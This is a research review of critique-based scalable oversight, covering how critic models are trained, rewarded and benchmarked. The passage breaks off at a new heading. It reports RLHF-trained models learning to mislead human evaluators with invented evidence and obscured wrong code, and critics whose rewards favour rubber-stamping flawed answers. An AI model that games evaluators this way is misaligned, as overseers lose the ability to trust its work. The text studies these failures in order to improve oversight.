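# Critique-based scalable oversight: how model critiques are written, screened and combined

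## What is oversight by critique, and why might it work?

In oversight by critique, one model points out flaws in another model's output, and a person or an automated judge uses those criticisms to decide how good the output is. It is one kind of scalable oversight, which covers methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks too hard or too long for them to evaluate unaided. Some researchers define scalable oversight more narrowly, with the goal of having a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one (*Confirmation bias*, 2025). Critiques can help even without this gap in ability, because a reviewer as capable as the author still overlooks flaws.

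The need for oversight by critique comes from how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a sample of a model's outputs. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and then adjust the first model until it produces outputs that the reward model scores highly. The developers want correct work, but they optimize a prediction of how people with limited time would rate it. On easy tasks, the predicted ratings, people's actual ratings and the correctness of the work mostly agree. They diverge when the work is hard to check. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) points out that few people can spot every bug in a codebase or every factual error in a long essay. On such tasks, a model can raise its score by making its errors harder to see.

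### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in human evaluators. They trained small language models, of about seven billion parameters, on two tasks. In the first, the model received a question about a long story, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The reward came from either a reward model trained on human judgments of such arguments or a general one trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbot replies. In the second task, the model wrote programs and received a reward for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. These tests stood in for the simple tests that people wrote in a pilot study.

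The team then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering. The readers had three minutes per answer, and the students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators judged outputs for 250 questions from each dataset, without knowing whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted as correct |
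|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. After training, the story model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less when it argued for a wrong answer. The incorrect programs became harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests. One of them passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem failed the evaluator's first test, even though it passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests.

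These numbers need a large qualification. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the code and found that the reward model never saw the story, while the model in training saw only its opening. They estimate that 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. A model trained this way can hardly learn to answer correctly, so it can learn little besides persuasion. They reran the setting with the general reward model, gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and reward no longer rose while accuracy fell.

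The rerun covers only one of the three settings and includes no human evaluators. In a control run, Chandna and colleagues put the shortened stories back but kept their other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance and the reward hacking still did not return, so missing text cannot be the whole cause. The original team replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators cannot read long sources either. On that reading, the experiment shows what RLHF does in the extreme case where the reward carries almost no information about correctness, and its effect sizes should not be applied to ordinary training. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general risk, and other evidence supports it. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%, while empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading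 with true statements) all became more frequent in a benchmark of marketplace conversations.

### What a critique is

A critique is a text that points out one or more specific flaws in an output. The generator is the model that writes the output, and the critic is the model that writes the critique; one model may do both. The evaluator is the person or model that makes the final judgment. In the notation of *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), the generator maps a question Q to an answer A, and the critic maps the pair (Q, A) to a critique C. The evaluator then judges A with access to C. The generator can also use C to write a refinement, which is a new version of the answer.

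In an example from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a user asked ChatGPT for a Python function that opens files only if they are in the folder "/safedir". The program checked whether the file's full path started with "/safedir". The critic quoted this check and objected that files in a folder with a similar name would pass it. A person can confirm this in a few seconds, because "/safedir-old" starts with the same characters.

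A reward model would have given the same program a score. A low score suggests that something may be wrong but gives the evaluator nothing specific to check, so an evaluator who disagrees with it can't settle the question. A critique contains a specific claim, which the evaluator can check and may find to be false.

Critique also differs from debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a judge, and from consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions. A critic has no assigned answer to defend, and basic critique has one round and no rebuttal. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments on debate and consultancy and reports that judges are less accurate under consultancy when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. The distinction between critique and debate is not sharp, since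 *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a debate whose critic is "closer to a verifier than an advocate". McAleese and colleagues concede that a single critique may be much weaker than an exchange in which models can explain a problem step by step.

### Checking a flaw against finding one

Oversight by critique rests on the assumption that a flaw is easier to check once somebody has named it than to find. Saunders and colleagues built a simple test case from the addition of two six-digit numbers. In one example, the question was 505579 + 900050 and the answer given was 1505629. According to the critique, the sixth digit from the right should be 4. To check this, the evaluator only needs to see that 5 + 9 makes 14 in that column and that 0 + 0 in the column to its right cannot produce a carry. The digit should therefore be 4, and the answer is wrong. Without the critique,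 the evaluator would have to work through the sum column by column until they found the error.

Checking the critique saves little time here, but the saving grows with the length of the work, because a named flaw takes about as long to check in a long calculation as in a short one. The example is also favorable by design, since Saunders and colleagues chose their artificial tasks partly because critiques of them are easier to evaluate than the answers. Critiques can also be easier to evaluate than answers when the task involves ordinary text. One of their models' story summaries set the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique objected that the setting was a video game, and the story's last words, "Minecraft Steve", confirm this.

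They also gave the assumption a theoretical form, borrowed from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. If people must demonstrate a task, a model can learn only what people can do themselves. If people evaluate finished answers, the reachable problems resemble the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check even where they may be slow to find. Critiques add a further level. Write V(Q, A, C) for the statement "the evaluator, after checking, accepts critique C of answer A". Training then looks for an answer that satisfies

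∃A ∀C ¬V(Q, A, C),

that is, an answer against which no critique survives the evaluator's check. The evaluator never has to judge A as a whole. In return, the formula takes for granted that the critic will produce a sound critique whenever one exists, and that the evaluator's checks come out right. Human evaluators and trained models guarantee neither.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), a different team from that of the 2024 study, tested a related assumption on people in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They gave 32 university graduates five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Some participants answered directly. Others received two of these answers, compared them in writing and gave their own answer. At a third stage, participants also received two of those comparisons. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for direct answers to 83% at the second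 stage and 91% at the third, and each stage took roughly 15 minutes per question.

Part of that gain comes from accumulated work, because a judgment at the last stage builds on four earlier pieces of work. A majority vote among five direct answers, which takes about as much work, already reached 82% in mathematics. Over the five sets, the last stage beat such a vote by between 1.6 and 8.8 points, and one question accounts for 1.6 points. The "critiques" here also chose between two answers instead of naming a flaw in one, so they are only indirect evidence for oversight by critique. When AI models wrote the earlier stages, on harder mathematics, human accuracy rose from 44% unaided to 69% and then 70%, but fell to 66% at a third level of critique. In these tests, checking work does seem easier than doing it, but the margin varies a lot with the task and does not keep growing as levels are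 added.

### Where the assumption fails

Matters of taste are the clearest exception. If two readers want different things from a story, one may see a flaw where the other sees a strength, and Saunders and colleagues note that no output may then be free of valid critiques. Taste also affects more ordinary tasks. Checking whether a summary omits a fact is easy, but deciding whether the omission matters takes judgment. In the same study, evaluators who ranked critiques by helpfulness agreed with one another about 75% of the time, no more often than when they ranked the answers themselves. Ranking critiques is a different task from confirming that a flaw exists, but the result gives reason to doubt that a critique is always easier to judge than an answer.

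Flaws spread over a long work can also be hard to show. A contradiction between page 3 and page 90 is still simple, since the critic can quote both sentences, but a program whose parts each work but do not fit together may have no line to quote. McAleese and colleagues tested their critic on short pieces of code and say they did not study bugs that extend over many lines, which may be hard to locate or explain. Some flaws are hard to put into words at all, just as most people can tell a posed smile from a real one but would struggle to say how.

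Finally, a critique can be as hard to judge as the answer. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to solve climate change, where a serious objection would raise complicated economic questions that may in turn depend on predictions about the climate. In such a field, a judge may be unable to tell whether a critique has found a real flaw in a bad answer or is misleading them about a good one.

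One response is to include a limit on checking effort in the definition of a valid critique. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), a critique consists of a claim and a witness, meaning evidence such as a counterexample or a failing test, and it is valid only if a verifier upholds it within a fixed budget. A critic may also object that the answer is too obscure to verify within that budget, which makes the generator partly responsible for giving an answer that can be checked. The drawback is that a real flaw with no short demonstration can't be raised as a valid critique, unless the critic can turn it into a complaint about obscurity.

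### From proposals to trained critics

The idea grew out of three proposals from 2018. Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed iterated amplification, which builds a training signal for a hard question from answers to easier subquestions. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate*, whose only experiment used images of handwritten digits. Jan Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. In this method, people train assistants on tasks they can evaluate, then use those assistants to evaluate harder tasks, and repeat. Writing critiques is a natural first task for such an assistant.

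At the time, no language model could do that job on realistic material. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained critics on human-written examples and thought that models had "only recently reached a scale" at which realistic critiquing was possible. Two years later, McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, called that work the closest predecessor of their own code critic and described critique as only the first step of recursive reward modeling.

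### Two ways for a critic to be wrong

A critic can miss a real flaw or report one that does not exist, which is called a false critique. Precision and recall measure these errors separately. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws that the critic reports. Suppose a program has five bugs. A critic that lists four problems, three of them real, has a precision of 3/4 and a recall of 3/5. A critic that lists twelve problems, including all five bugs, has a precision of 5/12 and a recall of 1. The longer list suits an evaluator who has time to test every item. An evaluator with less time may do better with the shorter list, and may come to distrust the longer one and ignore it.

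Precision and recall tend to trade off. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, and that models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. They counted both invented bugs and nitpicks against precision, although nitpicks are true and merely too minor to matter. When an answer is flawless, there is nothing to recall, and every flaw the critic reports is false. The lack of a convincing critique is strong evidence that an answer is good only if the critic's recall is high.

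Systems that rely on critiques manage these errors in three steps. First, the critic writes critiques, and any flaw they don't mention will be missed in the later steps too. The system then screens the critiques to remove false ones and nitpicks while keeping those that identify real problems. Finally, it combines the remaining critiques into a single verdict. Agreement among several critics is much weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes.

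## How are models trained to write critiques?

A language model will criticize almost any text on request, but without further training its criticism helps little. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter programming model, criticize and revise its own solutions to competition problems. The share of solutions that passed all tests rose only from 7.9% to 8.4%, because nearly as many revisions broke a working program as fixed a broken one.

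Ideally, developers would reward a critic for reporting every real flaw in an answer and nothing else. That would require a complete list of the flaws in each training answer, which nobody has for hard tasks. Instead, they reward critiques that resemble ones people wrote, that human raters approve of, that lead to successful revisions, or that agree with the reasons people give for a verdict. A critic can do well on any of these measures and still miss real flaws or report false ones.

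### Imitating human critiques

Saunders and colleagues trained a single model on six related tasks using supervised fine-tuning. In this method, people write examples of the desired output, and training makes the model more likely to produce similar text.

| Task | What the model receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | Question | Answer |
| Judging an answer | Question, answer | Whether the answer has flaws (yes or no) |
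| Critiquing | Question, answer | Critique |
| Judging a critique | Question, answer, critique | Whether the critique is valid and helpful (yes or no) |
| Refining with a critique | Question, answer, critique | New answer |
| Refining without a critique | Question, answer | New answer |

Most of the questions asked for a summary of one aspect of a short text, such as the setting of a story. Hired labelers wrote more than 6,000 of these questions and accompanying summaries for more than 2,000 passages.

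Most of the tasks need an answer or a critique as input, so the team collected data in rounds. In the first round, labelers wrote summaries, and the team trained a model on those alone. Labelers then marked whether each of this model's summaries had flaws, and wrote critiques and improved versions. The team trained a new model on all the data collected so far and had it critique model-written summaries. In the last round, labelers marked which of those critiques were valid and helpful. Because of this order, the critic was trained on mistakes that models make, which may differ from those of human writers.

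Joint training, in which one model learns to write both the answers and the critiques, was also meant to give the critic access to any information the generator has about its own mistakes. A separate, weaker critic might lack that information.

The two yes-or-no tasks also produce scores. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The team needed these scores because the critic could not decline to write a critique. In the training data, a critique always followed the judgment that the answer had flaws, and in use the team forced the model to write one even when the answer was perfect. The scores can be used to decide whether an answer is worth criticizing and whether the critique is worth keeping.

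Labelers who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than labelers who worked alone. But imitation rewards a critique for resembling a labeler's text, and only indirectly for being true. In the Minecraft example, "the setting is a board game" differs by one word from the correct objection that the setting is a video game. The training penalizes the wrong word but gives it no extra weight for making the critique false. The critic also learns only from flaws that people found, so the method helps least on the tasks where people most need help. Demonstrations are also expensive. When McAleese and colleagues later paid experienced programmers to review short pieces of code, the median review took about fifty minutes.

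### Ranking critiques of code with known bugs

McAleese and colleagues replaced demonstrations with ratings to train their code critic, CriticGPT. A rater only has to compare finished critiques, but this is hard when the rater doesn't know what is wrong with the code. Suppose one critique warns that a function fails on empty lists and another warns of a rare conflict between two processes. To rank them, the rater would have to find out whether either problem exists and whether both critiques missed something worse.

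The team had contractors insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and describe each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The contractors also ran an existing critic on the altered program three times and were supposed to confirm that it missed the bug at least once. The team did not strictly enforce this rule, but reports that it made the bugs noticeably harder to find for both the researchers and the critics. The team replaced the existing critic twice during the project, so later bugs were tested against an early version of CriticGPT.

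The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered program, three written by models and one made from the contractor's own bug description. The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it mentioned the known bug, whether it missed other severe problems, whether it contained invented problems or nitpicks, and how good it was overall. The rest was ordinary RLHF, with a reward model trained on the overall rankings and PPO as the reinforcement learning algorithm.

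When code has a known bug, raters can say definitively whether a critique mentions it. Contractors agreed with one another far more on this question than on whether a critique was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. When they compared critiques of ordinary low-rated code with no reference bug, they often disagreed about which was better, so a reward model trained on such comparisons learns partly from noise. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse on both inserted and naturally occurring bugs. That result comes from an automated evaluation by GPT-4, because the team didn't think these critics were worth a human evaluation.

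CriticGPT also used a search over candidate critiques. Raters preferred its critiques to human-written ones in 63% of comparisons on naturally occurring bugs and in more than 80% on inserted bugs. The team roughly extrapolated that an ordinary ChatGPT model would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch as many inserted bugs as CriticGPT did without the search.

The method has two gaps. First, the bugs people insert differ from the ones models produce. The team found that the critic learned to leave out types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Without the search, it was less comprehensive on natural bugs than the production version of ChatGPT, although that model had also received more training. Second, raters can check only one claim in a critique against the known bug. The reward for the other claims still depends on what a rater finds convincing. In one published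 sample, CriticGPT comments on a short encryption program, and the team notes that at least one comment describes a problem that does not exist.

McAleese and colleagues suggested that models could eventually insert the bugs themselves. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, tried this on mathematics with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general model with 72 billion parameters. The errors it inserted were simple and repetitive, mostly arithmetic slips and confused variables. After training on 170,000 such examples, the critic led to a correct solution in 49% of cases, down from 53% before this training.

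### Rewarding critiques that lead to a correct revision

In mathematics and programming, critiques can be scored without raters. The critic criticizes an answer, someone revises the answer in response, and the critique's score depends on whether the revision matches an answer key or passes a set of tests.

Tang and colleagues used a form of this idea to select training data for their method, SCRIT. They started with 452,000 mathematics problems with known answers, had seven models solve them, and kept the problems with at least one correct and one incorrect solution. When asked to criticize a wrong solution directly, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct often approved it, which the team calls rubber-stamping, so they also gave it a correct solution to the same problem. The model first worked out the main ideas of the correct solution, then went through the wrong one step by step, stopped at the first error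 and wrote a correction. The same model then checked the correction without the reference solution, and the team kept the critique only if the model found nothing wrong. About 51% of 665,000 critiques passed. The team fine-tuned the model on 170,000 of these, leaving out the reference solutions so that it would learn to criticize without them.

The trained critic's corrections of deliberately wrong solutions were right 50.0% of the time, up from 39.7% and close to the 51.6% of o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. Accuracy rose from 57.7% to 62.1% on a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions, but only from 61.7% to 62.9% on the model's own solutions. Locating the first error remained much harder. The critic's score on this task, which combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions, rose from 37.8 to 45.0, while o1-mini scored 58.9.

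SCRIT's filter lets through any error in a correction that the model can't detect. It also kept only 27% of critiques on olympiad problems, compared with 92% on grade-school problems, so the training data is thinnest on hard problems, where a critic would be most useful. Still, removing the filter lowered the error-location score by 3 points in a smaller experiment with 10,000 examples.

Xie and colleagues applied the signal more directly, in a method called CTRL. They first had Qwen2.5-Coder write critiques while showing it the test results, including the exact error message when a program failed some of its tests. They then fine-tuned the model on these critiques without showing it the test results, and trained it further with reinforcement learning on 18,820 programming problems. For each program, the critic wrote a group of critiques, and an unchanged copy of Qwen2.5-Coder revised the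 program once for each critique. Training reinforced the critiques whose revisions passed the tests more often than the group's average.

On CodeContests, a benchmark of competition problems, one round of criticism and revision with CTRL raised the pass rate from 7.9% to 11.8%. With GPT-4o, a stronger model, as the critic, the rate reached 10.7%. After five rounds, it was 16.2% with CTRL and 12.5% with GPT-4o. The benefit came from reinforcement learning, since the fine-tuning stage alone gave a pass rate of 8.4%, the same as untrained self-criticism, and caused revisions to break more working programs.

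The trained critic also helped a generator stronger than itself, raising GPT-4o's pass rate on CodeContests from 20.6% to 25.5% over five rounds. But on LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent problems, GPT-4o did better with critiques from the untrained Qwen2.5-Coder than with those from CTRL.

### Earning the reward while misjudging the answer

A person who uses critiques for oversight mainly wants to know whether the answer is flawed. Correct revisions are only indirect evidence that a critic can tell whether it is. The table lists four possible outcomes when a correct revision earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0.

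| Original answer | Critique | What the generator does | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Approves the answer | Leaves it unchanged | 0 |
| Wrong | Names the real flaw | Fails to repair it | 0 |
| Correct | Approves the answer | Leaves it unchanged | 1 |
| Correct | Reports a flaw that does not exist | Ignores the critique | 1 |

In both pairs, a sound judgment and a bad one earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor correct judgments whenever the generator can't repair an error or doesn't act on a false critique.

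It can even give the critic a reason to judge badly. Suppose an objection leads the generator to repair a wrong answer with probability *f* and to spoil a correct one with probability *b*, while approval leaves the answer as it is. If the critic's best estimate is that an answer is correct with probability *p*, approving it earns *p* on average, and objecting earns *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*f*. Objecting pays only when

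(1 − *p*)*f* > *pb*.

With a weak generator, *f* might be 0.1 and *b* 0.3. Objecting then raises the critic's expected reward only if *p* is below 0.25, so the critic does better by approving an answer that has a 70% chance of being wrong. Rewarding the improvement from the first answer to the second doesn't change this threshold, because it only subtracts the first answer's correctness, which the critique cannot affect.

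Developers could instead reward repairs more, for example by giving 1 for turning a wrong answer into a correct one and 0.2 for keeping a correct answer correct. The condition becomes (1 − *p*)*f* > 0.2*pb*. With the same numbers, the threshold rises to 0.625, so the critic should object to answers that are 60% likely to be correct.

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found both patterns when they trained a three-billion-parameter critic, Qwen2.5-3B, on grade-school mathematics. Two of the rewards, one for the revision's correctness and one for its improvement over the original answer, produced a conservative critic that spoiled fewer correct answers but did little to repair wrong ones. A third reward, which favored repairs, produced an aggressive critic that repaired more answers but also put more correct ones at risk. Under each reward, the critic got better at recognizing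 either correct or incorrect answers and worse at recognizing the other kind.

CTRL's results fit this account, although Xie and colleagues do not emphasize it. Reinforcement learning raised the pass rate after revision by more than three points over the fine-tuned critic. The critic's score for telling working programs from failing ones rose only from 68.6 to 69.1, because the critic improved on one class and declined on the other.

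Xi and colleagues respond by training judgment first. In stage one of Critique-RL, the critic judges each step and the final answer, and it earns a reward of 1 if its verdict on the answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. The generator doesn't revise its answers in this stage, so its ability can't affect the reward. Stage two adds a reward for a correct revision, keeps the reward for a correct verdict at a weight of 0.2, and adds a penalty for drifting away from the stage-one critic. The table compares the result, in percentages, with two other ways of training the same critic. The generator and critic have seven billion parameters each.

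| Critic | MATH: correct after revision | MATH: correct verdicts | GSM8K: correct after revision | GSM8K: correct verdicts | AQuA: correct after revision | AQuA: correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | – | 75.7 | – | 63.4 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51.8 | 67.6 | 78.8 | 79.4 | 59.5 | 68.7 |
| CTRL | 53.9 | 71.4 | 81.4 | 83.4 | 65.0 | 71.7 |
| Critique-RL | 58.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 | 90.4 | 65.8 | 78.1 |

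The paper's headline gain of 9 points is an average over the three benchmarks, compared with using no critic. The average gain over CTRL, which Xi and colleagues retrained on these models and problems, is about 4 points in accuracy after revision and 9 points in correct verdicts. The gain in verdicts matters more for oversight. Better verdicts hardly improved the revised answers on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice problems.

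Experiments with the three-billion-parameter model suggest that the critic's verdicts can become less accurate again. When the team removed the verdict reward and the drift penalty from stage two, the share of correct verdicts fell from 82.8% to 77.7% on MATH and from 69.9% to 61.6% on AQuA. Skipping stage one lowered accuracy less, since stage two also rewards correct verdicts.

Critique-RL rewards the critic for reaching the right verdict and for giving advice that works, but it does not check whether the critique names the real flaw. A critic that rejects a wrong solution by faulting a correct step still receives the full verdict reward. If the generator then solves the problem from scratch, the critic also receives the revision reward.

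### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

The problem gets worse when a critic can guess. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied critics that compare two responses in writing and then pick the better one. Researchers call these critics generative reward models because they produce text, whereas an ordinary reward model produces only a score. Developers usually train them by rewarding each choice that matches a person's choice. Suppose such a critic finds the decisive difference in half of all pairs and guesses at random in the rest. It will pick the right response 75% of the time, and in a third of those cases it will have no valid reason. A guess rarely produces the right answer to a mathematics problem, so a correct answer there is better evidence of correct reasoning.

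In one example, a critic compared two short explanations of the French Revolution. It wrote that both were factually correct and chose the first for its better structure. The human annotator had also chosen the first, but because the second contained historical errors. Training on choices alone would fully reward this critique, even though it wrongly describes the second explanation as accurate.

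To measure how often this happens, Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the critics' reasons with those of human annotators. Among correct choices, the reasons didn't match in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a specialized critic with seven billion parameters. These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat, since a critic can have a good reason that the annotator didn't mention. The team checked Gemini's comparisons by hand on only 49 examples and found 92% of them correct.

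The RM-NLHF training method gives the critic a reward of 0 for a wrong choice and 1 for a right choice, plus a bonus if the choice is right and the critic's main points match those in a human critique. A language model extracts the main points from both critiques and calculates the critic's precision *P* and recall *R*, treating the human's points as the real flaws. A critic that chose correctly gets the bonus if its F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), is above 0.5.

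The team first tried recall alone, and the critic learned to list too many criticisms. When they switched to the F1 score, the critic learned late in training to repeat the same criticism many times. The team then told the model doing the comparison to check for repetition first.

Only about 36,000 of the 164,000 training pairs came with human critiques. In a preliminary experiment, applying the bonus to only some pairs worked worse than using no bonus. The team therefore trained another model to predict the bonus for the remaining pairs, and kept updating it as the critic's writing changed.

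The resulting 32-billion-parameter critic chose correctly in 73.0% of cases on average across seven benchmarks. Two earlier critics built on the same base model but trained only on choices reached 70.4% and 70.1%, and GPT-5 reached 74.6% without special training. The paper reports an average of 64.8% for the seven-billion-parameter version, but its seven benchmark scores average 63.4%. Training without the bonus gave 61.6%, so the bonus added about 2 points.

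Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, argue that a single similarity score throws away most of what a human critique contains. Their method turns human critiques into checklists. From 12,000 of them, a helper model learns to write, for any pair of responses, a list of the points that a good critique should make. A second helper marks each point as covered, missing or misstated. If the critique covers *m* points, omits *u* and misstates *e*, its score is

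2*m* / (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*).

A critique that covers three of five points, omits one and misstates one scores 6/9, or about 0.67. The critic receives this score as a bonus only when it also picks the right response, as in RM-NLHF.

EnGRICH also uses the checklist when all of the critic's attempts at a pair pick the wrong response. The training algorithm compares attempts at the same pair, so these attempts earn equal rewards and the critic learns nothing from them. EnGRICH then selects one attempt and asks the critic to revise it, showing which checklist points it missed or misstated but not which response is better. If the revised critique picks the right response, it replaces the failed attempt in training. The checklist and the revision step are used only during training.

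Li and colleagues used the same 60,000 pairs to train EnGRICH, RM-NLHF and a critic rewarded only for its choices. They trained a fourth critic by imitation, using only the 12,000 pairs that came with human critiques. The table gives the average percentage of correct choices over seven benchmarks, which overlap only partly with those of Wang and colleagues.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
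| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitation of the 12,000 human critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on choices alone | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

RM-NLHF barely differs from training on choices alone here, which casts some doubt on how far its advantage carries over to other models and data. Plain imitation made the smaller critic worse. EnGRICH's gain of about 3 points depends on training the checklist writer throughout. When Li and colleagues froze the writer after its initial training on human critiques, the larger critic's average fell to 66.7%, slightly below its average with no human critiques.

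Including the checklist score in the reward improves the critic's reasons more than its choices. In the larger critic, 17% of correct choices rested on reasons that did not match the human critique, compared with 26% without the checklist score. Some of this improvement is expected, because the test measures agreement with human critiques and the training rewards nearly the same thing.

Agreement with people's reasons is also an imperfect measure of whether a critique is correct. If a critic reports a real flaw that the annotator overlooked, RM-NLHF counts it against precision, just as it would an invented one. EnGRICH has the opposite weakness, because it scores only the points on the checklist and doesn't penalize false criticism about anything else. Both methods also need people who can say correctly why one response is better. If they can't, their written reasons may be wrong, and a critic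 trained to match them will learn the same mistakes.

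## How good are critics, and do they report every flaw they can detect?

Critics are hard to evaluate for the same reason they are hard to train, which is that nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a hard answer. Researchers can ask people to rate critiques, check whether a critique mentions a known flaw, or compare it with an expert's account of what is wrong. These methods measure only what the critic wrote. A critic may also detect flaws that it never mentions, and measuring those takes a different kind of experiment.

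### Ratings and known bugs

McAleese and colleagues evaluated CriticGPT with essentially the same rating form they used to train it. The question about the known bug is a proxy for recall, but it covers only one flaw, and a critique that catches it may miss several others. The form also measures comprehensiveness, meaning that the critique misses no clear and severe problem, but raters can only penalize omissions they notice. The questions about invented problems and nitpicks don't measure precision, because raters record whether a critique contains any, not how many. Suppose each claim has a 10% chance of being false, independently of the others. A critique with two claims then has a 19% chance of containing a false one, and a critique with eight has a 57% chance, although both have an expected precision of 90%.

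Raters saw four critiques of the same program side by side, without knowing who wrote them, because people rate more consistently within such a comparison. The team converted the ratings into Elo scores, which chess players use. A critic with score *R*<sub>A</sub> beats one with score *R*<sub>B</sub> with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400)).

CriticGPT's 63% win rate against human critiques of naturally occurring bugs corresponds to a lead of about 90 Elo points. Elo scores rank critics but do not show whether any is good enough. CriticGPT's critiques contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than ChatGPT's but many more than human critiques did. McAleese and colleagues call the absolute rate "still quite high".

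The choice of bugs also affects the result. The natural bugs came from programs in which a contractor had already found a clear problem, and they were easier to spot and less severe than the inserted ones. This test set therefore leaves out the natural bugs that people overlook, where a critic would help most.

### Calling an answer flawed and naming the flaw

A benchmark doesn't need human raters if it scores only the critic's verdict. CriticBench (2024) counts a critique as good whenever it correctly labels the answer as right or wrong. *RealCritic* (2025) gives an example of a poor critique that passes this test. The grading scheme in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* avoids this with a separate category, "wrong problem", for critiques that object to a flawed answer but misidentify the flaw.

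*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models detect and describe errors in long solutions. Four of its five datasets cover medicine, science, mathematics and programming. The fifth, CELS, covers law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language whose grammar is based on logic. A model reads a question and a solution, labels the solution correct or flawed, and describes any errors. A Claude Sonnet model then decides whether this description matches an expert's. In science and mathematics, the description has to identify the first error. In CELS, the model being tested judges each sentence separately.

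The table gives the best result on each task among models from 2024 and 2025, next to a baseline.

| Material | Verdict (F1): best model | Verdict (F1): baseline | Right flaw named: best model | Right flaw named: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80.4% | 34.4% |
| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | – | 69.1% | 78.5% (o3) |
| Mathematics | 0.87 | – | 87.4% | 90.5% (o3) |
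| Python programs | 0.98 | 0.98 | – | – |
| Arguments about Python programs | 0.97 | 0.89 | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| CELS: law | 0.90 | 0.91 | 81.9% | 58.7% |
| CELS: Lojban | 0.90 | 0.92 | 86.6% | 86.7% |
| CELS: surgery | 0.94 | 0.94 | 81.9% | 84.6% |

The two kinds of score use different scales, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading. F1 here treats correct solutions as the items to find, so a model that approved everything would score 0.67 on the science questions, where half of the solutions are correct. The flaw-naming score is the percentage of flawed solutions for which the model described the right error.

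Differences between models are better evidence that giving a correct verdict and naming the flaw are distinct abilities. On the science questions, GPT-4o's verdicts were about as good as Claude Opus 4's and o3-mini's, but it was worse at naming the flaw. An evaluator who saw only the verdicts would consider the three models about equally useful.

The medical baseline is a single clinician, while the reference answers draw on several, so the low score partly reflects disagreement among doctors. The surgery baseline is a majority vote of three clinicians, and the best model does no better. For science and mathematics, the baseline is o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, rather than a human. Recchia and colleagues gave o3 both the correct and the flawed solution, told it which was which, and asked for the first error. On the science questions, its description matched the author's 78.5% of the time.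 The best model without this help reached 69.1%, so it evidently missed some errors that a model can find when given the correct solution. Much of o3's 21.5% mismatch rate may come from ambiguity about which error is first.

The hardest task used arguments whose conclusion about a Python program was correct but whose reasoning was faulty. The best model identified the flaw in 40.1% of cases, compared with 26.4% for the human baseline. Both models and annotators often missed subtle errors in these arguments.

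### Newer models on mathematical proofs

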